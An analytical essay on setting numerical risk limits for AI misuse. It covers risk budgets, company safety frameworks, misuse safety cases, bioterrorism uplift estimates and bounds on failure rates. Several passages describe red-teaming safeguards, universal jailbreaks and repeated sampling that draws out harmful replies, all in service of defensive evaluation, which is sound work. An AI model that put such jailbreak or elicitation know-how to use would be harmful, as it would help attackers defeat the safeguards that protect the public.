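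A serious argument for counting competitors in the baseline is that withholding help prevents little harm if an attacker can get the same help from a rival's model. Fortune reported in April 2025 that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues more broadly that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Koessler and colleagues warn that with this reasoning, every company may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

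A fixed baseline avoids gradual drift. For its threshold on new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic gives the example of comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. But nobody can observe that world any more, so as other technology changes, analysts have to guess more and more about what attackers could have done without newer models.

### Dividing a budget

Suppose a government accepts a 1% chance, over ten years, that AI causes at least one attack or accident that kills a thousand people. The table divides this hypothetical risk budget down to the level of a single conversation.

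| Share of the budget | Calculation | Permitted chance |
|---|---|---|
| All AI, ten years | | 1 in 100 |
| All AI, one year | ÷ 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Biological attacks only | × 40% | 1 in 2,500 |
| One of ten developers | ÷ 10 | 1 in 25,000 |
| One of that developer's four models | ÷ 4 | 1 in 100,000 |
| One of that model's 10 billion yearly conversations | ÷ 10 billion | 1 in 1,000,000,000,000,000 |

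The division works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances:

P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B).

If the risk from each source stays within its share, the total stays within the overall limit, whether or not the events are independent. The exception is harm that nobody includes in an estimate. If an attacker gets half a plan from one company's model and half from another's, each company may find that its own model could not have caused the attack.

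The 40% share for biological attacks is a choice, and a sensible planner would also reserve some of the acceptable risk for hazards nobody has thought of. US rocket launch regulators used to limit debris, toxic release and blast each to 30 expected casualties per million launches. In 2016 they replaced these limits with a combined limit of 100 per million. A launch with 80 for debris and 5 each for toxic release and blast, or 90 in total, fails the old rule but passes the new one. A combined limit lets engineers reduce whichever hazard is cheapest to reduce, but it requires them to add the hazards up. AI companies mostly judge each hazard separately, and Ziosi and colleagues found that rules for judging the total are often missing or unstated.

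**Developers.** Suppose ten developers each adopt the government's yearly limit for all AI, 1 in 1,000, as their own. Each estimates its risk at 0.8 in 1,000, so each complies. If their risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes a disaster is

1 − (1 − 0.0008)^10 ≈ 0.8%,

or about 8 in 1,000, eight times the government's limit. Giving each developer a limit of 1 in 10,000 would solve the problem until an eleventh company entered the market. Then either the others would have to accept smaller shares or the newcomer would have none. Equal shares are also awkward when one company has most of the users, because it must then meet a far stricter limit per conversation than its small rivals.

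If every model had its own risk limit but nobody capped the total for each developer, a developer could increase the risk it was allowed by releasing more models. A limit on the developer's total risk removes that incentive and also lets the developer retire a risky old model to make room for a new one.

A 12-month risk budget fits the way companies plan, but Koessler and colleagues note that developing a biological weapon may take several years. If a conversation in 2026 contributes to an attack in 2029, a budget that counts only harm occurring in the same year as the conversation never includes the attack. Counting later harm in the year of the conversation is safer, though it makes the estimate harder.

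When the total number of harmful outputs is capped, the permitted rate is the cap divided by the number of uses. The imaginary chatbot in the previous section sends a billion replies a day, of which one in 100,000 is harmful, so it exactly meets a cap of 10,000 harmful replies a day. If use grows to 10 billion replies a day, the same rate produces 100,000 harmful replies, so the permitted rate must fall to one in a million.

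A developer could object that the benefits have also grown tenfold, and that aviation's limit per flight hour also lets the number of failures rise with traffic. That argument is reasonable for ordinary harms but weaker for a pandemic, which would also kill people who never use the chatbot and gain little from its growth.

Growth in harmless use also lowers the rate without making anyone safer, as with the messages about suicide in the previous section. A limit on the rate alone would therefore let a growing developer weaken its safeguards and still comply.

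### What the law and company policies require

European rules let companies choose the number. A developer that signs the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk (roughly, large-scale harm from the most advanced models). The developer may give a percentage or only a label such as "moderate" or "unlikely".

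For the main hazards, the developer must also define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It must leave a safety margin in case its tests missed an ability or users defeat its safeguards. It must also explain why its criteria keep each risk and the overall risk acceptable, and it may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. A company can do all this without stating what probability of catastrophe it would accept. Each assessment covers one company's model, so ten companies could all comply while their combined risk grew too large.

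The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show compliance with the EU's AI Act without following the Code, and that the Commission's enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. These fines may discourage companies from publishing a precise limit, since a numerical limit is easier to violate than a promise to act appropriately.

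Stelling and colleagues judged the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. No company stated the risk it accepts as a combination of probability and severity. Some did define the severity. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and xAI's threshold for misuse was more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion. Neither gave a probability it would accept. None of the 12 set a measurable limit for safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

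Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version named the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. The version in force since July 2026 separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. For basic chemical and biological weapons, this version recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. It does not specify what probability would count as significant. Anthropic (2026) also says that its new Risk Reports quantify the risk from all its deployed models, but these estimates do not set a limit unless the company also commits to a maximum.

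In a May 2026 document on how its practices fit the new laws, OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The framework dates from April 2025, so the assessment's finding still applies to it. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the framework's standard for misuse, that safeguards should "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and objects that it is unclear how much assurance would be enough.

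As of late 2026, neither Anthropic's capability thresholds nor OpenAI's framework includes an accepted probability of harm. The same was found for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in December 2025, though later revisions could have changed that.

### Whose risk it is, and who may accept it

Suppose an AI system adds a one-in-a-million chance each year of a pandemic that kills everyone on Earth. Each person's added risk is one in a million per year, on the border of what British nuclear regulators call "broadly acceptable". With eight billion people, the expected number of deaths is 8,000 a year. A limit on individual risk does not account for how many people share that risk, which is one reason many regulators also set "societal" limits for accidents that kill many people at once.

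Limits on the expected total have a different weakness, which is that they let benefits to some people offset harm to others. Suppose a chatbot's medical advice saves 1,000 of its users each year, but the chatbot also helps attackers kill 100 people who never used it. Keeping the chatbot saves a net 900 lives a year. A critic can reply that the 100 gained nothing from it and never agreed to the risk, and that benefits to other people do not make up for that.

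People who defend judging by the total reply that the 1,000 people who would die without the chatbot matter just as much. They can add that requiring everyone's consent would rule out cars, which also kill people who do not drive. This defense is strongest when the same people share the benefits and the dangers, as most people do with roads. It is weaker for someone without internet access, who could die in an AI-assisted pandemic but gets little from chatbots.

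A limit on each person's risk is a compromise between these views. It lets people impose small risks on one another without asking, but forbids large ones even when the total benefit is greater. Koessler and colleagues think that risk thresholds draw most strongly on maximising welfare, but can be designed to make room for fairness. For example, American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits where the people at risk are in schools, hospitals or prisons.

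AI companies are poorly placed to choose the risk limit because they earn the revenue while other people bear much of the risk. In American aviation, the regulator, not the manufacturer, decides how often catastrophic accidents may happen. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set limits for AI too. Regulators can consult the public first, as American nuclear regulators did. Stelling and colleagues found almost no sign in company frameworks of outside guidance or public input on how much risk to accept. Anthropic writes that third parties should probably decide whether developers' arguments for safety are adequate.

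A national regulator has a limited mandate. American nuclear safety goals cover the risk to individuals within one mile of a plant and to the population within 50 miles, nearly all of whom live under the government that sets the goals. An AI-assisted attack, however, could happen anywhere, so if regulators in Washington or Brussels accept some chance of a pandemic, they accept it on behalf of people in Nairobi and Jakarta, who have no vote in either place.

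## Bounding the harm an AI system adds through misuse

Suppose a regulator allows a chatbot to add at most 50 expected deaths a year through one kind of attack. To show that it complies, the developer has to estimate how many people such attacks would kill without the chatbot, how many they would kill with it, and how much difference the safeguards make. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) sets out a method for this. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example involves an imaginary developer whose AI could help a lone amateur with less than $30,000 cause large-scale harm.

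### Measuring safeguards in hours

Clymer and colleagues measure how much of an attacker's time the safeguards use up, rather than the percentage of jailbreak attempts that succeed. That percentage is hard to convert into an estimate of risk, because a determined attacker can keep trying.

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the help an attacker would need. The developer then pays a red team to get these requests answered despite the safeguards, and records how many answers each member has obtained after a given number of hours. Each answer gets a score between 0 and 1 for how useful it is compared with the same model's answer without safeguards. The red team should be more skilled than the amateurs it stands in for and have at least the same resources, so that real attackers are unlikely to be faster.

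Account bans would keep interrupting this test, so the developer measures the delay they cause separately. A second team finds out how long a banned user needs to regain access, and the developer adds that time to a red teamer's total each time the rules would have banned them. The total then includes the time added by refusals, classifiers and bans.

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) co-wrote the paper. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains the purpose of this work. Test results can guide a decision about whether to release a model only if someone has worked out what safeguard performance corresponds to a given level of risk.

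### From hours to expected deaths

The calculation has five main inputs:

- a is the number of attempts per year, counting only those on which someone spends more than two weeks.
- D is the average damage done by a successful attempt.
- f(t) is the distribution of the time t that attackers invest.
- p(t) is the chance of success for someone who invests time t. It has one curve for a world without the AI, one for the AI without safeguards, and one for the AI with them.
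- E(r) is the extra time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards.

The yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The integral is the average chance of success over all attackers, with each length of time weighted by the share of attackers who invest it. The uplift is the difference between two such risks:

U = R(system with safeguards) − R(no system).

Experts estimate the success curve without AI, and tests of the model's abilities help them estimate the curve for the AI without safeguards. The third curve follows from the red team's results. If an attacker can use Q answers a day, then r requests take r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them, so

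p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q).

In other words, the attacker reaches the same chance of success but later, and some attackers give up before then.

In a hypothetical case, 100 people a year attempt an attack that would kill 1,000 people if it succeeded. Eighty of them give up after one month and the other twenty after six. Without safeguards, the AI gives an attacker no chance of success after two weeks' work, a 0.1% chance after one month, 0.6% after three and 1.1% after six. The safeguards double the time the work takes, so six months of work with them gives the same chance of success as three months without.

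| | Chance after one month (80 people) | Chance after six months (20 people) | Average chance | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 100 |
| AI without safeguards | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.3% | 300 |
| AI with safeguards | 0 | 0.6% | 0.12% | 120 |

The AI adds 200 expected deaths a year without safeguards and 20 with them, so the version with safeguards is within the regulator's limit of 50.

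These figures use the no-AI curve for the no-AI case, as the paper's definitions require. The paper's printed equation instead uses the curve for the AI without safeguards there, which must be a mistake. It would give 120 − 300 = −180, meaning that releasing the AI would save 180 lives a year.

Very strong safeguards can produce a similar error even with the right curves. If they made everything take six times as long, an attacker would have a 0.1% chance of success after six months of effort, compared with 0.5% without AI. A sensible attacker would stop using the AI, so an analyst should never let the curve for the AI with safeguards fall below the no-AI curve.

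There is only limited evidence on how long attackers persist. In a GovAI report, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) used case studies of bomb plots and biological crimes, data on how terrorists prepare, and a survey of forecasters to estimate that about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the required effort doubles. By this estimate, of those who put in one month, about a third would put in three months and 8% would put in a year. As a rough check, Righetti looked at how long people keep up diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions.

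If most attackers quit early, a delay of a few months can remove most of the danger. In that case, an AI also raises the overall success rate much more by helping people who would quit after three months than by helping the few who would work for years.

### Six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list the assumptions behind the model:

1. Nobody succeeds with less than two weeks' work.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
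3. Attempts are independent of one another.
4. The AI affects the risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
5. Attackers send the same requests in the same order whether or not there are safeguards, and only spend longer getting answers.
6. Attackers want a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more.

They acknowledge that some of these assumptions are false, but think a developer can make each one conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. This is easier for some assumptions than for others.

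The fixed number of attempts is among the weakest assumptions, because an AI that makes attacks easier may also lead more people to try. If 120 people a year attempt the hypothetical attack once the AI is available, rather than 100, expected deaths with safeguards rise from 120 to 144, and the AI adds 44 deaths instead of 20. A 20% increase in attempts more than doubles the added deaths because they are a small difference between two larger numbers.

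The assumption that AI only saves time has the same weakness. If the AI also helped attackers choose a method that killed 1,200 people instead of 1,000, that too would raise the uplift from 20 to 44. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a more general formula that lets AI change every factor:

added harm = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀),

where N is the number of attempts, P the chance of success and h the harm per success, with AI (1) and without it (0). In the invented case, safeguards hold the rise in P to 20%. If N and h also rise by 20%, the AI adds 73 deaths a year and breaks the limit.

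There is some evidence that all these factors increase together. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a study led by SaferAI, models nine kinds of cyberattack. In these models, AI increased the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage, and no single factor was the main one across the nine. But human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine. For the others, a language model simulated several experts, and one human reviewed its answers.

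If the attempts aren't independent, the worst disaster can be larger even though expected deaths stay the same, as with the replies that shared a hidden flaw. If all 100 people rely on one method that works for everyone or for no one, the 120 expected deaths come from a 0.12% chance of 100,000 deaths.

The more practical problem is that attackers can learn from one another. A jailbreak that took a skilled person weeks to find may take others very little time to copy. The red team's average would then badly overstate the effort a typical attacker needs.

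Making every input conservative can also overstate the harm. An analyst who doubled the number of attempts, the damage and the added chance of success would report 160 added deaths instead of 20, and might block a system that easily meets the limit. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations could end up "crying wolf".

### When safeguards suddenly fail

Clymer and colleagues simulated the effect of a shared jailbreak that works on practically any request. In the simulation, attackers begin their attempts at random times. The jailbreak becomes available on a chosen date, and from then on the AI behaves as if it had no safeguards. Attackers who are partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at a faster pace.

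The risk rises gradually because an attack still takes months of work. In the published run, it takes three months to cross the hypothetical developer's threshold. The developer allows itself one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access, which leaves about two months to notice the problem. The run used illustrative parameters, so three months is not an estimate for any real AI, and Clymer and colleagues describe the one-month repair time as arbitrary.

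The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not change how many people attempt an attack, but a well-publicised jailbreak could lead to more attempts. The delay helps only against slow attacks. If an attacker needs just a few days of help, a one-month repair comes too late. Clymer and colleagues leave such attacks as an open problem.

A simpler calculation for the invented case assumes that attackers benefit immediately. The AI adds deaths at a rate of 20 a year while its safeguards work and 200 a year while they do not. If they fail for two months of the year, it adds

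20 × 10/12 + 200 × 2/12 = 50,

which uses up the whole limit. A developer that expected one such failure a year would have to repair it within two months, counting the time it takes to notice. Stronger safeguards would lower the first term but not the second.

### Turning a capability test into expected deaths

Clymer and colleagues do not estimate the danger of any real attack. Righetti tries to, for one scenario: an individual, or a group of up to five people, makes a virus and causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. The model multiplies six factors:

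expected deaths a year = people with the education and money × share able to make the virus × share who would overcome practical obstacles, such as the police × share who would try in a given year × chance that a release becomes an epidemic × deaths in such an epidemic

Righetti then supposes that an AI passes two tests. In the first, a trial finds that it enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus in a laboratory. In the second, it helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of experts rates as satisfactory. The estimates are for an AI without safeguards:

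| | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk grows only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people do not have a doctorate in biology, and Righetti considers people without one much less likely to attempt an attack.

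Righetti assumes that AI would also increase the number of attempts, because people without such a doctorate would be twice as likely to try once they knew that AI had improved their chances. Multiplying Righetti's central values gives a yearly chance of about 1.1% with this doubling and about 0.7% without it, so nearly half of the added risk comes from an effect that Clymer and colleagues leave out.

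In another scenario, AI or other technology also helps identify more dangerous viruses. The number of capable people stays at 981,000, but expected deaths rise to 52,000 a year, mainly because the average epidemic kills 10 million people instead of 2.5 million. A safeguard evaluation that measured only time would miss most of that increase.

### What trials with novices found

The gap between the success curves with and without AI is one of the few inputs that researchers can test directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups had eight weeks to work on harmless stand-ins for the steps in making a virus, with a fully equipped laboratory and internet access. One group also had leading AI models with their safety classifiers turned off.

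Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. People with AI got further on average and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Hong and colleagues, who include Righetti, then pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35. For a typical single task, the figure was about 1.4. If AI multiplied the average success chance in the invented case by 1.32, it would add 32 deaths a year to the 100 expected without AI. The low end of the range would mean 31 fewer deaths a year, and the high end 135 more. One of the largest trials of its kind therefore can't show whether an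 AI like this, without safeguards, would stay within a limit of 50.

Tests on a computer suggest a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. If the chance of a successful attack rose in the same proportion, a developer would predict 240 added deaths in the invented case, not 32. Correct answers on a screen are easier to obtain than working experiments, so the laboratory result is better evidence about laboratory skill. But the laboratory result concerns models from mid-2025 and gives no upper limit for later ones. Neither trial tested whether attackers could obtain materials or avoid the police.

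### How far experts disagree

Where no trial exists, analysts have to ask experts, which is called expert elicitation. Murray and colleagues had nine cybersecurity specialists estimate each factor for ransomware attacks on small businesses. The specialists gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range, then discussed their reasons and estimated again. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because only probabilities are capped at 1. One specialist's estimate for a factor with AI was only a third of its value without AI, perhaps because the specialist overlooked that baseline.

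Language models acting as experts estimated probabilities close to the humans' but quantities up to 70% lower. Their estimates of the total increase in risk could be less than a tenth of the humans'. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures yet.

Righetti asked six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, to review the bioterrorism model. Their median estimate with AI was 8,000 deaths a year, compared with Righetti's 14,000. That is close for a question like this, but they had read a draft containing Righetti's estimates, which may have influenced them. The uncertainty was also very wide. Righetti's 90% range ran from about 1,200 to 305,000 deaths, and some reviewers' ranges for the same input did not overlap.

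The laboratory trial gave a rare chance to check expert predictions against a result. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before they knew the outcome. The median prediction was that 27% of participants with AI would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting 40%, and superforecasters were the most accurate, predicting 16%. This is only one result, but it suggests caution about relying on subject specialists for every input.

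The same people estimated the chance that humans would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After they learned the result of the trial and saw one another's forecasts, the median fell to 0.2% and the range narrowed considerably.

They also estimated the risk if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. Their median estimate roughly doubled, a much weaker link between skill and risk than in Righetti's model. The link is weaker partly because their question included accidental releases, which help for novices would probably not affect much.

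In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median forecast among 46 experts was a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several specified abilities. Experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* thought two measures together would bring the risk back close to its starting level: keeping the most advanced models closed and protected against jailbreaks, and requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Screening would also make attacks harder for people who never use AI.

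Some conclusions hold up despite all this disagreement. The share of the added harm that remains after safeguards is

(p_with − p_none) / (p_without − p_none),

where each p is now an average chance of success. In the invented case this is 0.02/0.2, or 10%. The number of attempts and the damage per success cancel out, provided the AI does not change them. Two experts who disagree a hundredfold about the number of attackers can therefore agree that the safeguards remove 90% of the added deaths, though not on whether the remaining 10% is acceptable.

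Anterola and colleagues work in the other direction, from a limit on harm to the safeguards it would require. Their illustrative calculation for cyberattacks assumes $500 billion of worldwide damage a year without AI. They estimate that unrestricted public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. Keeping the addition below $1 billion would mean cutting attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of the unrestricted level. The starting figure could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which would change that 1.5% to between about 7% and 0.7%. They count no benefit from defenders' use of AI, and most of their other inputs are their own assumptions. For biological attacks, they judged the evidence too thin to propose any number.

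## What a bound on the rate says about the worst case

A limit of one harmful reply in a billion applies to the average over everything users send, but an attacker needs only one message that works. How well the limit protects against that attacker depends largely on how common the message was in the traffic the developer used to measure the rate.

### From the average to a single message

Let D(x) be the share of traffic that consists of message x, and p(x) its elicitation probability, here the chance that a reply to it is harmful. A failure rate of at most ε means

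Σ D(x) × p(x) ≤ ε.

No term in this sum is negative, so no single term can exceed the total. Therefore D(x) × p(x) ≤ ε for every message, or

p(x) ≤ ε / D(x).

With a limit of one in a billion (ε = 10⁻⁹), this gives:

| Share of traffic | Highest elicitation probability the limit allows |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion or less | 1, meaning certain failure |

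A limit on the overall failure rate tightly restricts how often the AI can fail on common messages, but it allows the AI to fail every time on a message whose share of all messages is no larger than the limit. Many long messages are probably that rare, since only one person ever types them.

The same argument applies to a group of messages. If the overall rate is below one in a billion, the average failure rate among the 0.05% of messages with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent is at most 10⁻⁹ / 0.0005, or one in 500,000.

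The limit also caps the share of traffic that can be dangerous. The share of messages with an elicitation probability above τ can't exceed ε/τ, because those messages alone would otherwise push the average over ε. If ε is one in a billion and τ is 1%, the cap is one message in ten million. A chatbot that receives a billion messages a day could still get up to 100 such messages.

A deterministic model always gives the same reply to the same input, so p(x) is either 0 or 1. Each failing input therefore adds its whole share of traffic to the failure rate. If the rate is below the probability of the rarest allowed input, no allowed input fails. Suppose a ticket machine accepts only 10,000 fixed requests, and the rarest makes up one in a million of those it receives. A true failure rate below one in a million would then be a worst-case guarantee.

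Bounding the failure rate is an impractical way to rule out failure on every free-text input. Ten words chosen from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10⁴⁰ different messages, so at least one of them has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ or less. To rule out failure on that message, the developer would have to show that the failure rate is lower than the message's probability.

### When the traffic changes

Suppose that new use makes no message more than K times as likely as before. If Q(x) is the new share of message x, then Q(x) ≤ K × D(x), and the new failure rate is

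Σ Q(x) × p(x) ≤ K × Σ D(x) × p(x) ≤ Kε.

With ε = 10⁻⁹ and K = 10,000, the new rate is at most 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000. A chatbot that sends a billion replies a day could go from one harmful reply a day to 10,000.

An attacker might send only one rare prompt, over and over. If that prompt made up one part in 10¹⁵ of the old traffic, it is 10¹⁵ times as common in the attacker's traffic, so K must be at least 10¹⁵. The bound Kε is then a million, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. If the prompt had zero probability in the old traffic, no finite K is large enough.

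Computer scientists use the same condition in smoothed analysis, which studies how algorithms perform against an opponent with limited control over their inputs. In *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021), the opponent chooses a new input distribution at each step, after seeing the earlier results, but cannot raise any input's probability density above a fixed multiple of its original value. When that multiple is 1, the opponent has no influence and the analysis is average-case. As the multiple grows, the analysis approaches the worst case. The results in *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) hold for any known starting distribution, but a chatbot developer knows the starting distribution only from samples of past traffic.

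The bound Kε is often too pessimistic. The highest rate that such a change can produce is the average elicitation probability over the worst 1/K of the original traffic. This is the conditional value at risk again, as *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) explains. If every message has an elicitation probability of one in a billion, no change in traffic affects the rate. If one message in a billion fails every time and the rest never do, a 10,000-fold increase in the failing messages raises the rate to the full Kε, one in 100,000.

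An evaluator can also exclude changes that seem implausible. The method in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) finds the worst subpopulation while holding the distribution of chosen variables fixed. A hospital could use it to ask how a diagnostic model would perform if patients became sicker but their age distribution stayed the same.

A K of 10 might be believable for a system that reads standard insurance forms, but any figure would be hard to defend for a public chatbot. If someone posts a jailbreak online and its share of traffic rises from one in a trillion to one in a million, K is already a million, and the one-in-a-billion limit guarantees only a rate below one in 1,000.

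### Why "never" needs a probability

A language model that samples its replies normally gives every possible next piece of text some probability above zero, so almost any reply can follow almost any prompt. If a harmful reply has 100 pieces and each has a one-in-1,000 chance, the whole reply has a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰. The model still fails a requirement that this reply be impossible, although nobody would ever see it happen.

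Other harmful replies are rare, but repeated sampling can find them. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models without using jailbreaks. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful reply. Even innocent rewording could change a request's probability of getting a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

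Some theory supports this. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove under certain assumptions that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt makes that behaviour likely. The main one is that the model is a mixture of a well-behaved part and a clearly distinguishable badly behaved part.

Turning off random sampling makes the model deterministic, but it then fails every time on any request it still answers harmfully. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, mentions another way to remove the randomness, by treating the random draws as part of the input, so that each pair of message and draw either fails or doesn't. But there are so many pairs that the rarest has a tiny probability, so a bound on the failure rate again proves nothing about most of them.

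A usable worst-case standard therefore sets a probability that harmful replies must stay below. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) apply such a standard to one prompt at a time. They call a prompt safe if the chance of an acceptable reply is at least τ, and risky otherwise. Their software computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on that chance, and a prompt stays undecided while τ lies between them. They estimate the share of risky prompts in a distribution by checking a random sample. They tested five models on privacy, insecure code and toxicity, using adversarial instructions wrapped around the same requests. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of these prompts were risky for every model and task.

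Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, set a limit that covers all prompts at once. For every prompt x and every forbidden reply y,

P(y | x) ≤ ε.

One of their examples is a health chatbot that should not help with tax fraud. Their method adds a second "guide" model, trained only on text about the permitted subject. The main model drafts a reply, and the system releases it only if the main model did not find it too much more probable than the guide does. The guide never reads the prompt, so an attacker's wording cannot affect its estimate. For any prompt, the chance of a particular reply is at most

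number of drafts allowed × maximum permitted ratio × the guide's probability for that reply.

If the guide gives a paragraph about tax fraud a probability of 10⁻³⁰, the permitted ratio for a reply of that length is 10¹⁸, and the system allows ten drafts, no prompt can raise the paragraph's probability above 10⁻¹¹. Wolf and colleagues' result is about models on their own, so it does not rule out guarantees from a filter like this.

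Emde and colleagues suggest an ε of about 10⁻⁹ for a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden reply a year. Such a service handles about 315 million requests a year, so any one forbidden reply would appear at most about once every three years. But the limit applies to each forbidden reply separately. With 1,000 forbidden replies, each at the limit, the service could produce 315 a year. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that adding up every forbidden reply is impractical, and certify their systems against a finite set of examples.

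### One failure or a million

A limit on the failure rate doesn't determine whether failures happen separately or together. If a million deployments of a model each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing today, the expected number of failures is one, whether the deployments fail independently or there is a one-in-a-million chance that they all fail at once.

| How the deployments fail | Expected failures | Chance of at least one | Number when it happens |
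|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 | 63% | Usually 1 or 2 |
| In 1,000 separate groups of 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | Usually 1,000 |
| All together | 1 | 1 in a million | 1,000,000 |

When many systems fail for one shared reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. (The expected number is easy to mistake for the chance of at least one. Angell and colleagues do this in a footnote, where they treat both as roughly 1 for a million queries with a one-in-a-million risk each.)

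If every failure does the same harm, the three arrangements have the same expected harm. Their expected harm differs when failures make one another worse. For example, a hospital can send patients elsewhere when its own system fails, but not when every other hospital's system has failed too. If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, the expected harm is 2 units when deployments fail independently and a million units when they all fail together.

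Failures in AI deployments can have many common causes. Copies of a model share weights, and a developer may update them all on the same day. One jailbreak may work on all of them, and a news event may prompt millions of people to ask about the same thing.

Shared causes also make testing less informative. A million test replies collected on one afternoon are a large sample of what users ask, but only one observation of whatever the replies have in common, such as the date or software version. If a fault appears only after a certain date, testing more replies before that date won't reveal it.

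A specification can limit the size of a failure as well as the average failure rate. It could require, for example, that the chance of more than 1,000 deployments failing on the same day be below one in a million per year. A developer might meet such a limit by updating a few deployments at a time or by using different models for backup, neither of which needs to change the average rate.

### When an average is enough

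The researcher Paul Christiano, in *low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions. They care about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

In this setting, a change in traffic does limited harm. The system may perform badly on unfamiliar inputs for a while, but its mistakes during that time have minor consequences, and its developer keeps training it on those inputs. Nobody has to predict the difficult inputs.

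More formally, let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions the AI makes before training on new data takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always behaves as intended, to the order of

ρ × k × √T.

Suppose the worst decision costs $10 and retraining takes effect after 1,000 decisions. Ignoring the constant this kind of formula omits, the total permitted loss is $100 million after 100 million decisions, or $1 per decision. After 10 billion decisions it is $1 billion, or 10 cents per decision. The average falls because the total loss grows more slowly than the number of decisions.

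If one decision could cost $1 trillion, the formula would permit a loss larger than the world economy. The formula is useful only when ρ × k, the most damage the AI can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

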